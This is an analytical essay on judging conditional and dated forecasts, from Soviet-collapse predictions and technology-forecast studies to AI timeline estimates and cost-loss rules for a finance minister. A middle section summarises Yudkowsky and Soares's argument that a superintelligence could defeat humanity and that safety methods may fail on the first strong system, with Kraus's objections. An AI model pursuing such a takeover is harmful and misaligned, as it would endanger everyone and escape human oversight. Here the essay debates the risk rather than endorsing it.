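The few people who predicted the end of the Soviet Union also look good in hindsight. In *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* (1970), the dissident Andrei Amalrik expected the country to fall apart in the first half of the 1980s, after a war with China. Western reviewers admired the essay as literature, but few treated it as a serious forecast. There was no such war, and the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. A reader checking in 1985 would have marked Amalrik wrong, although he had been closer to the truth than the many experts who expected the country to survive.

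In *La Chute finale* (1976), the French scholar Emmanuel Todd took rising infant mortality and suicide as signs that Soviet society was failing. Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society* quotes his prediction that the country would dissolve "in ten, twenty or thirty years". Todd therefore said more about timing than a purely structural forecaster would. His range ran from 1986 to 2006, and the collapse came in 1991.

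Randall Collins, an American sociologist, argued in an essay that the Soviet Union had overextended its empire. He wrote it around 1980 and published it in 1986, according to *re* (Sanderson, 1995), a message to a sociologists' mailing list. Sanderson accepted that Collins had predicted the Soviet collapse but suspected that Collins might have been lucky, and was not convinced that he had found the right cause. Others have questioned how firmly Collins predicted the collapse before 1990.

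*Macrohistory* (Collins, 1999) presents a broader theory in which revolutions begin with strain on the state's finances rather than with public discontent. This would help forecasters, because it is harder for a government to hide that it has run out of money than for people to hide their opinions from pollsters. But Trubitsyn (2018), in a critique also titled *Macrohistory*, objects that Collins lacks direct sociological research to support his main claims.

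The management writer Peter Drucker concluded much later, in *The New Realities* (1989), that the Soviet Union would soon fall. He drew on economic data, what politicians and journalists were saying, and the mood of Soviet citizens. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the collapse within a year of the book, but the country lasted for about two. Drucker used to say that he made no forecasts and only told people the consequences of what was already happening. Predicting the collapse that way took less extrapolation in 1989 than it had for Todd in 1976.

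All four men correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would break up, but they gave different reasons. The country may have had several fatal weaknesses and so could have collapsed in many ways, or some of the forecasters may have been right by luck. We can't tell which from the collapse alone, so it helps to test the same kind of reasoning on another case. Todd later provided one in *After the Empire*, which predicted that the United States would lose its dominance as Europe rose and the dollar lost its special place in world finance. The blogger Elhefnawy (2024) points out that this had not happened two decades later. One success and one failure are too few to judge Todd's approach, but anyone who knew only about the Soviet forecast would trust his approach too much.

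### A later arrival meets a different world

Forecasters who leave out the date assume the consequences will be much the same whenever the change comes. Ord disputes this in his essay for Forethought, which compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. In 2028, the United States would probably have the same president as when he was writing, and the leading AI companies and their methods would be familiar. By 2035, a financial bust might have wiped out those companies, American limits on chip sales might have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry, and high unemployment might have changed what voters would accept. Ord notes that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, did not exist nine years before he wrote.

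MIRI credits Szilard with correctly predicting that nuclear bombs could play a critical role in the conflict with Germany. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, about two months before the first bomb was ready.

The problem also affects the minister's tax forecast. Suppose her adviser thinks AI has a 40% chance of taking over office work early, when the tax system will look much as it does now, and a 60% chance of doing so late, when parliament may have shifted taxes from wages to profits. The adviser puts the chance of a large fall in receipts at 80% in the early case and 30% in the late one. The overall chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%, or 50%. If new evidence raises the chance of an early arrival to 70%, the overall figure becomes 65%, although the adviser has learned nothing new about taxes. So an adviser who says "50%" and refuses to discuss dates is still relying on estimates of timing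 that the minister can't see.

One reply is to give the two figures separately and say which conditions each assumes. Another is to focus on consequences that depend less on the circumstances at the time. A government that relies on wage taxes will lose revenue if total wages fall, whoever is president. Which company or country will control the most powerful AI depends much more on the year.

### When people dispute the consequence

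Leaving out the date does not make the rest of a forecast reliable. Communications of the ACM recounts that in 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world of 1992. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main means of transport, governments to be smaller and trade to end war. Exhibitors of the time also believed that electricity, telephones and cars would bring peace and prosperity. Those inventions already existed, so the exhibitors did not have to guess when they would arrive, but they still misjudged what would follow.

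The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. By "it" they mean superintelligence, AI that exceeds every person at almost every mental task. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. This limit partly answers Ord, because the claim would no longer apply if researchers learned to build such systems safely first.

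Kraus considers the claim unproven. He is unsure how hard it would be to align a superintelligence, or make it pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and change course. He also doubts that a hostile superintelligence would necessarily win. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories might stop it, and so might other AI systems.

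Kraus's remaining doubt is about what happens before superintelligence arrives, and here his view is close to Ord's. Job losses, scams or attacks involving weaker AI could alarm the public and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about this because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. More years before superintelligence would mean more chances for such a response, so the likelihood of the outcome they predict depends partly on the date they decline to give.

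If the book's forecast came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so readers need something they can check earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that safety methods which work on AI too weak to kill everyone will fail on the first AI that is strong enough. Kraus says they do not make clear why the break should be so sharp. Researchers can see whether today's methods keep working as systems improve. Repeated failures would make the forecast more believable, but continued success would count against it only a little, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the break to come later.

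### Making "eventually" testable

Nobody can refute a forecast that a roulette player will "eventually" lose everything, but this hardly matters, because anyone can work out the odds by counting the pockets on the wheel. Few forecasters of social change have evidence that good, so they need to say what would count against their forecasts.

The minister's adviser can make the condition and the outcome measurable and set a time limit that starts when the condition is met. The adviser should also explain why the condition would lead to the outcome. For example, firms might replace salaried staff and pay the savings to shareholders, whose income the government taxes more lightly. The minister's officials can then check each step and may notice that the forecast would not apply if parliament raised taxes on shareholders first.

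The forecast also needs a base rate for comparison. An 80% chance that receipts will fall by a tenth within three years is much more informative if such a fall happens in 5% of ordinary three-year periods than if it happens in 60% of them. Greenwood and colleagues' 53% is informative because readers can compare it with 14%.

Even then, the minister might wait decades for AI to do half the office work, and a forecaster can't be proved wrong if the condition is never met. So the adviser should look for a smaller case that will come sooner. Translation or bookkeeping firms might hand half their work to AI years before everyone else. If the income tax from those industries held steady for three years afterwards, and their former staff had not found equally well-paid jobs elsewhere, the adviser should lower the 80% without waiting for the rest of the economy.

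## Checking how dated forecasts have fared

Many dated forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. A dated forecast can fail because the event never happens or because it happens at another time. Suppose a finance minister retrains workers because her adviser tells her that AI will be doing most office work by 2035. She will have retrained them too early if it takes until 2045, and for nothing if it never happens. Researchers who check old forecasts differ in how they treat events that happen late, which helps explain why one group reports a success rate of 14% for long-range technology forecasts and another reports 76%.

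### Technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked for what distinguishes accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method and how many years ahead the predicted event was. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of that number of years before or after the predicted date. For forecasts made in 2000, a technology predicted for 2010 had to appear between 2007 and 2013, and one predicted for 2020 had to appear between 2014 and 2026.

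About 38% of forecasts of ten years or less succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, despite their wider margins of error. Of the nine attributes, only a forecast's method and how far ahead it looked made a statistically significant difference. Forecasters who extended measured trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at picking events that eventually happened. Wrong dates were too early about as often as too late, so an adviser could not have corrected them by routinely adding a few years.

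New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the study, which grew out of work for the US Department of Defense. In an extension of the project, analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess, but could establish what had happened for only 1,055. This left fewer than half of the forecasts, the clearer ones on better documented subjects. The analysts also tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, but could not. Much of the accuracy seemed to depend on chance or on something they had not recorded.

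The 76% figure comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground forces' weapons and equipment, nearly all for 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the predictions from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, with partial credit in between, and the average was 0.76.

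Kott and Perconti used a much easier test of timing. They counted a prediction as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. A technology that arrived in 2003 therefore received the full score, although Fye and colleagues would have counted a 20-year forecast that was wrong by 17 years as a failure. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". Their result shows that people in the 1990s had a good idea of what was coming, but it is weak evidence of whether they could have named the year.

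The scores varied by subject, averaging 0.87 for predictions about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for those about guns, vehicles and armour. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar difference in older forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers steadily improving and getting cheaper, and so had a trend to extend.

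AI forecasters also have such a trend, in computing power, but Kahn and Wiener's overall result is less encouraging. If "very likely" means at least 80%, at least 80 of the 100 forecasts on their list should have come true.

Kott and Perconti did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they acknowledge is a serious gap. An army could have read 81 mostly correct predictions and still faced an enemy with a weapon that none of them mentioned.

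Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examines past forecasts to inform a foundation's long-range grantmaking. One forecast from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Another predicted wide access to a central store of information between 1971 and 1991. The internet made that true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

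Precise forecasts are much easier to learn from. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure that year was about 370, and it reached 380 about five years later. The forecast was therefore off by less than 3% in the amount but by about five years in the date. When something changes slowly, a small error in the amount can produce a large error in the date.

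### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

Technology forecasters seldom give probabilities, without which their calibration can't be checked. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability estimates, mostly about the following one to five years, from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. These experts beat chance, but specialists had trouble doing better than educated people from other fields, or than simple rules such as assuming that things would happen as often as in the past. People often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, a reading Tetlock himself rejects.

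He had also asked a few people about events up to 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts could be checked in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. Each forecaster thus gave three points on a timing distribution for each event.

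The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Someone who had always said 0% would have scored about 0.08, because most countries on the list never tested a bomb. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

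In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers published the average 25-year forecasts. These are the five countries that worried the specialists most:

| Country | Specialists' forecast | Others' forecast | Openly nuclear within 25 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes, 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes, 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes, 1998 |
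| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |

The specialists' 25-year forecasts would correctly rank a country that went nuclear above one that did not about 97% of the time, compared with 98% for their five-year forecasts. For borders, the corresponding figure fell more, from 86% at five years to 75% at 25 years. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributed the difference to how regular the causes are. A country that wants a bomb has to go through known technical steps, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

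This is the best evidence that people can say something useful about events 25 years away, but there is not much of it. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons. All the successes came from three countries, two of which appeared in both surveys. The scale had steps of 10%, so forecasters had to round small risks, and 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen questions that gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

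The specialists' success also shows that the exact timing of events matters less when the forecast window is long. India and Pakistan held their tests in May 1998. If both governments had waited two more years, the ten-year forecasts made in 1988 would have looked much worse, but the 25-year forecasts would have scored the same.

### Turchin's forecast of instability

The researcher Peter Turchin tried to date a rise in unrest, a harder problem than forecasting nuclear proliferation. In 2010 he wrote that the following decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Like Granovetter and Kuran, he accepted that nobody can predict the incident that sets off an uprising. But he thought the underlying pressure builds slowly enough to measure.

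Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the model and check the result. It calculates a Political Stress Indicator by multiplying three quantities:

- The first measures how easily the population could be mobilised. It rises when wages fall behind national income per head, when more people live in cities and when more of them are in their twenties.
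- The second measures competition within the elite, for money and for government posts.
- The third is the national debt as a share of national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

Because the model multiplies them, moderate changes add up quickly. If all three rise by half, the indicator more than triples.

To check the forecast, they counted demonstrations and riots of at least about 100 people in an international archive. Both had been falling in the United States and Britain before 2010, so extending the trend would have predicted continued calm, but both then rose about tenfold. France, Italy and Spain also saw sharp rises. The unrest was milder than before, however. Riots had outnumbered peaceful demonstrations when American unrest peaked in the late 1960s, but after 2010 demonstrations were five times as common as riots.

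Many people remember the forecast as being about the year 2020, but that year came from a separate argument. Time reported in June 2020 that Turchin had found turmoil in America about every 50 years between 1870 and 1970, which put the next peak around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of their model, partly because some societies do not have it, and they note that the peak expected around 1820 never came. The year was therefore based on the two intervals between three peaks.

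The New Statesman (2023) commented that Turchin "lucked out" when 2020 brought a pandemic and the protests over the murder of George Floyd. This is a fair objection to treating that year as a triumph for his forecast, since his model could not have predicted a virus. But luck in 2020 does not explain the rise in unrest that he and Korotayev measured, because their data stop in 2018.

Other weaknesses matter more. Turchin gave no probability and did not say how much unrest would count as "growing instability". He started from a quiet period, so a rise was more likely than it would have been in 1968. The rise was very similar in five countries, although the researchers had fully developed models for only two of them. The similarity fits his forecast for western Europe, but it would also fit a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis.

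The forecaster also helped assess his own forecast. Historians could provide an independent check, but few have taken an interest in this kind of research. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, a review of a later book by Turchin, Scheidel (2026) uses citation counts to show how little academic historians still engage with such research.

### An earthquake and an ocean current

Seismologists had a longer series at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, William Bakun and Allan Lindh (1985) expected the next one around 1988 and almost certainly before 1993. The US Geological Survey endorsed the forecast, and scientists installed instruments across the area.

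The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It was about the right size and on the right stretch of the fault, but it came 19 years after the forecast instead of three.

The gaps between the earlier earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh got their narrow range by treating the 1934 earthquake as having come about ten years early, which made the rest of the series look very regular. A standard 95% interval that weighted all five gaps equally and allowed for the small sample would have stretched to about 2010, and so included the actual date of 2004. It would have been too wide to justify much excitement in 1985. The instruments were still useful, because they recorded the 2004 earthquake in unusual detail, and scientists learned that there had been no clear warning signs in the days before it.

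Climate scientists are having a similar argument about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. It may have a threshold beyond which it would collapse, which would make northern Europe much colder. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, 2023) gives a central estimate of 2057 for the collapse if emissions continue on their current path, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

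The Ditlevsens relied on the way many systems behave as they approach a threshold. A ball in a shallow bowl rolls further after a knock than a ball in a deep one, and takes longer to settle. Similarly, a current that is losing stability should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should become larger and last longer. They looked for this pattern in sea temperatures south of Greenland since 1870, fitted a simple model to the data, and calculated when the current would reach the threshold.

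Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. Nobody measured the current directly for most of that period, so researchers have to infer its strength from sea temperatures, and the early records have large gaps. Ben-Yami's team repeated this kind of calculation with different temperature records, methods of inferring the current's strength and assumptions about how it behaves. The estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

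The Ditlevsens' 70-year range covered only the uncertainty that would remain if their model and data were right. The uncertainty about the model and data themselves turned out to be far larger. The Parkfield forecast had the same fault. Neither case shows that the danger is remote, and the range that Ben-Yami's group found still begins in the middle of this century.

Later work relies more on climate models than on the temperature record, and has not settled the matter. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that the circulation weakened but did not stop in 34 models, even under extreme warming or a large influx of fresh water. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, found that in models run beyond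 2100, the northern part of the circulation often did shut down under high emissions, decades after the mixing that drives it had failed. A coastal planner who asks for "the date of the collapse" could mean either the failure of the mixing or the later shutdown.

### Forecasts about AI

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong by decades. More recently, forecasters have often expected progress to come later than it did.

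A forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022 brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely moved either group towards the other. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, according to the website for *If Anyone Builds It*.

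A single surprise does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the miss was heavily penalized. Their Brier score on the question was about 0.95, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The AI specialists in the tournament did not do much better, with a forecast of 8.6%.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked them for years when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must hold a convincing conversation, answer difficult exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the community's estimates for 2021 to 2023, and the later figures come from Sarma and colleagues and from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026.

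| When users answered | Estimated arrival | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 2030 | 5 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first three figures to argue that AI progress keeps surprising forecasters. The estimate moved 16 years earlier in two years, which suggests that users had been too cautious in 2021. But it has since moved about two years later, even though AI systems kept improving. An adviser who had assumed in 2025 that the date would keep getting earlier would have been wrong. *AI 2027* has also revised its dates more than once.

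AI researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. Between its 2022 and 2023 editions, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Within a single edition, changing the form of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, researchers tend to give earlier dates when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50% than when asked for the chance by a particular year.

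The 69-year gap between the two milestones is harder to explain. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to slow adoption by firms, but respondents had instructions to consider only feasibility for both milestones. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The surveyed researchers apparently gave much later dates when they pictured whole occupations than when they pictured tasks. The medians look more like answers people worked out on the spot than estimates drawn from a settled distribution over dates.

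All of this makes the present range of forecasts difficult to interpret. The main ones, with the event that each describes, are:

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes an easier set of tests, with no robotics | August 2028 |
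| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, as described above | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI transforms civilisation as a whole | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
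| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible, because a company might automate its research in 2027 and civilisation might still take until 2038 to change. Kokotajlo and the surveyed researchers disagree more directly, since their milestones are fairly similar and their medians are 17 years apart. Part of that gap may exist because the survey predates three years of rapid progress.

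### The size and direction of the errors

Whether AI forecasts usually seem too early, as Simon's did, or too late depends partly on when one checks them, because a forecast cannot be shown to be too late until the event has happened. Suppose that ten forecasters predict transformative AI at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2070, and that it arrives in 2045. Someone who checks in 2041 will find four forecasts that were too early and none that was too late. Someone who checks in 2046 will find the same four, one that was exactly right and five that were too late.

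This is why the olympiad and Simon's prediction seem to support opposite conclusions. The olympiad medal has been won, so people can see which forecasters were too cautious. Machines still cannot do every kind of work, so the only forecasts of that event that can be shown to be wrong are the ones that were too early. Fye and colleagues examined a large collection of forecasts and found that they were too early about as often as too late. The record of past dates does not settle whether AI is different, so an adviser who thinks it is would need to argue from how AI is developing.

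The people who choose which forecasts to study also influence the result. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few brilliant predictions, while skeptics list a few embarrassing ones. Systematic collections reduce this bias, but they still miss forecasts that people kept private or worded too loosely to check. Muehlhauser could not find a study that scored a large, varied set of forecasts for ten or more years ahead and avoided the main problems, such as missing probabilities and the lack of a simple method for comparison. Later results from Tetlock and colleagues fill part of this gap, but only for forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons. Nobody yet knows whether 80% intervals for the dates of large social changes contain the true date 80% of the time.

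The record gives the adviser a rough idea of how much to trust a single year. Suppose that in 2026 the adviser names 2040 as the year when AI will do most office work. Fye and colleagues' margin of error would run from about 2036 to 2044, and only 14% of the long-range forecasts they checked fell within their margins. The misses include events that never happened, and the technologies may have been easier or harder to predict than this one. But unless the adviser has reason to expect a better result, the minister should assume that the year is more likely than not to be wrong by at least four years.

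## Working out whether the decision depends on the date

A date that is probably wrong by four years or more may still be good enough to act on. If the minister would do the same thing whether AI took over office work in 2030 or 2045, knowing the year would not help her decide. Before her adviser spends months improving the estimate, they should find out which of her decisions a better one could change.

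### The cost-loss rule

A simple test from weather forecasting can help show whether a decision depends on the date. A council has to decide whether to salt its roads on a winter evening. Salting costs C, and if ice forms on unsalted roads, accidents cost the council L. If the chance of ice is p, leaving the roads unsalted costs p × L on average, so salting is cheaper whenever p is more than C/L. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to work by the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

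L should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If salt stops only half the accidents, a threshold of 10% becomes 20%.

For the minister, p is the chance that the change comes while her precaution is in effect. Suppose she is considering three measures, each of which would prevent a separate $50 billion loss if AI took over office work in the next ten years. One forecaster puts the chance of that at 10% and another at 30%.

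| Cost of the measure | Threshold (C/L) | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4% | Prepare | Prepare |
| $10 billion | 20% | Do not prepare | Prepare |
| $20 billion | 40% | Do not prepare | Do not prepare |

The forecasters disagree by a factor of three, but they give the same advice about the cheapest measure and the most expensive one. The date affects the decision only when credible estimates fall on both sides of the date at which the best choice changes.

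The minister can also work out how much settling the disagreement is worth. If she trusts the forecasters equally, her own estimate is 20%, and she expects to lose $10 billion on average whether or not she takes the $10 billion measure. If she could learn from a study which forecaster to believe, then half the time she would skip the measure and face an average loss of $5 billion, and half the time she would pay $10 billion to prepare. That averages $7.5 billion, so the study is worth up to $2.5 billion to her. It is worth nothing for the other two measures, because she would make the same choice whatever the result.

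The probability has to cover the period the precaution lasts. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year and a precaution costs 8% of the loss, the precaution is not worth buying if it lasts only one year. It is worth buying if it lasts ten years, because the chance of the event over that period is about 40%.

A council that follows the rule every night should save money over many winters, even if it is sometimes unlucky, but the minister will face the automation of office work only once. *Meteorology 5540*, a set of university course notes, warns that a catastrophe may be too unlikely to meet the threshold and still ruin someone who ignored the risk. Homeowners buy fire insurance for this reason, although the premiums cost more on average than the fires. If the loss would leave the government unable to pay pensions, the minister can reasonably prepare at a probability somewhat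 below C/L.

### Projects that take years

Many precautions also take a long time to put in place. Suppose a retraining system costs $10 billion, takes five years to build, and would prevent a $50 billion loss if it were ready before AI took over office work. The adviser gives a 20% chance that AI takes over office work within five years, a 20% chance that it does so in the following five years, and a 60% chance that it does so later. If work starts now, there is an 80% chance that the system will be ready in time, well above the 20% needed to break even. Ignoring interest, the average gain is 0.8 × 50 − 10, or $30 billion.

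The minister might prefer to wait five years for better evidence. In the best case, she would then learn the exact date and build the system only if it would be ready in time. Her average gain would be 0.6 × (50 − 10), or $24 billion. This is less than she would gain on average by starting today, because after waiting she would be too late to prepare for an arrival in the following five years.

A forecast of very early arrival can be a reason not to start a long project. Ord's essay for Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. Anyone who is more than 80% sure that AI will take over office work within five years should reject the retraining system, because it probably wouldn't be finished in time. The system makes sense to people who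 expect AI in ten or thirty years, but not to people who expect it in two.

Even a distant date can call for immediate work if preparation takes long enough. If it takes 20 years, for example, somebody who expects very advanced AI in 15 years is already late. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls debates about AI timelines from when "short" meant 10 or 20 years. Those who expected very advanced AI that soon said that work on safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies should begin at once because it could take years or decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in the next 30 years and wanted to concentrate on its present problems.

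Some institutions are slow even when everyone agrees that a matter is urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI made research much faster, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be partly why its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If AI compressed a century of research into a decade, a month's delay would matter ten times as much. The paper concludes that people can reform slow institutions, or agree to share power, only if they begin before the acceleration.

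### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord tries to plan for AI without settling the date. He starts from the disagreement among experts, who come from different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no one person is well placed to judge. Ord argues that when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. Someone who names a narrow range of years is instead assuming that nearly everyone whose forecast falls outside it is mistaken.

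Many of the experts are also unsure themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave distributions for the year when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs then done remotely. Their medians differed widely, but the distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests a mixture of the three would be a reasonable estimate. Kokotajlo's distribution has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

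A mixture of the forecasts treats the forecasters as equally reliable. Someone who has found a specific error in one forecast has good reason to give it less weight, so disagreement alone does not require everyone to adopt the same broad distribution. But experts who read the same research may share a mistake, in which case even the mixture would be too narrow.

Ord then describes two ways policymakers misuse uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider a quiet year credible. Under the cost-loss rule, the mayor has replaced 20% with zero, and so will reject even precautions that are worth taking whenever the chance of an eruption exceeds 1%.

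The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will still be possible. A minister who waits has therefore chosen one of the least effective plans available, even if she feels she hasn't decided yet.

He advises people to hedge towards early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He believes that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little in this way. People who already work on AI safety may do it too much, and he wants more of them to take on projects that take several years to produce results, such as founding a research field or an organisation. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages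 people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined.

In his most precise example, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

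The same arithmetic applies to any slow project. If the chance of finishing too late is q, the project beats a quick alternative when it would do more than 1/(1 − q) times as much good if finished in time. That is 1.25 times as much for q = 20% and twice as much for q = 50%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also accepts that few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who probably will later, which makes immediate work more valuable and can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

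Ord's examples of slow projects are mostly ones that succeeded, including his own earlier book, *The Precipice*. Other slow projects failed, and anyone estimating the value of a new one should count those too. The 80% also depends on Ord's own distribution for when transformative AI will arrive. For someone who gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book loses half its value.

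### Whether early arrival deserves priority

Some readers who discussed the essay online accepted that people should have broad distributions but still thought most people should work on early arrival. They argued that few people are working on it, that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that the work is easier to aim while the leading companies, methods and politicians are familiar. They also argued that work for an early arrival carries over to a later one better than the reverse. Stronger security at an AI company in 2027 would still be useful in 2035, but a programme to interest schoolchildren in AI safety would do very little for an arrival in 2027.

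Many projects fit this pattern, but some do not. A donor who thinks AI is imminent might fund a company that promises to build it more carefully than its rivals. If AI would otherwise have taken another decade, the donor may have helped shorten the time available to make it safe.

A person's choice can depend on how much extra weight she gives the early years. For example, a student is considering a two-year master's degree that would make her 40% more effective afterwards. She thinks that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come during those two years and 85% later. If she starts work now, her influence is 0.15 + 0.85, or 1. If she takes the degree, it is 1.4 × 0.85, or 1.19, so she should study. But if work in the next two years counts three times as much, because so few people are doing it, starting now gives 3 × 0.15 + 0.85, or 1.30, while the degree still gives 1.19. She should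 then skip the degree, even though her forecast has not changed. The answer changes when the early years count about 2.3 times as much as the later ones, and she has little evidence for choosing a weight of 2 over 3, or the reverse.

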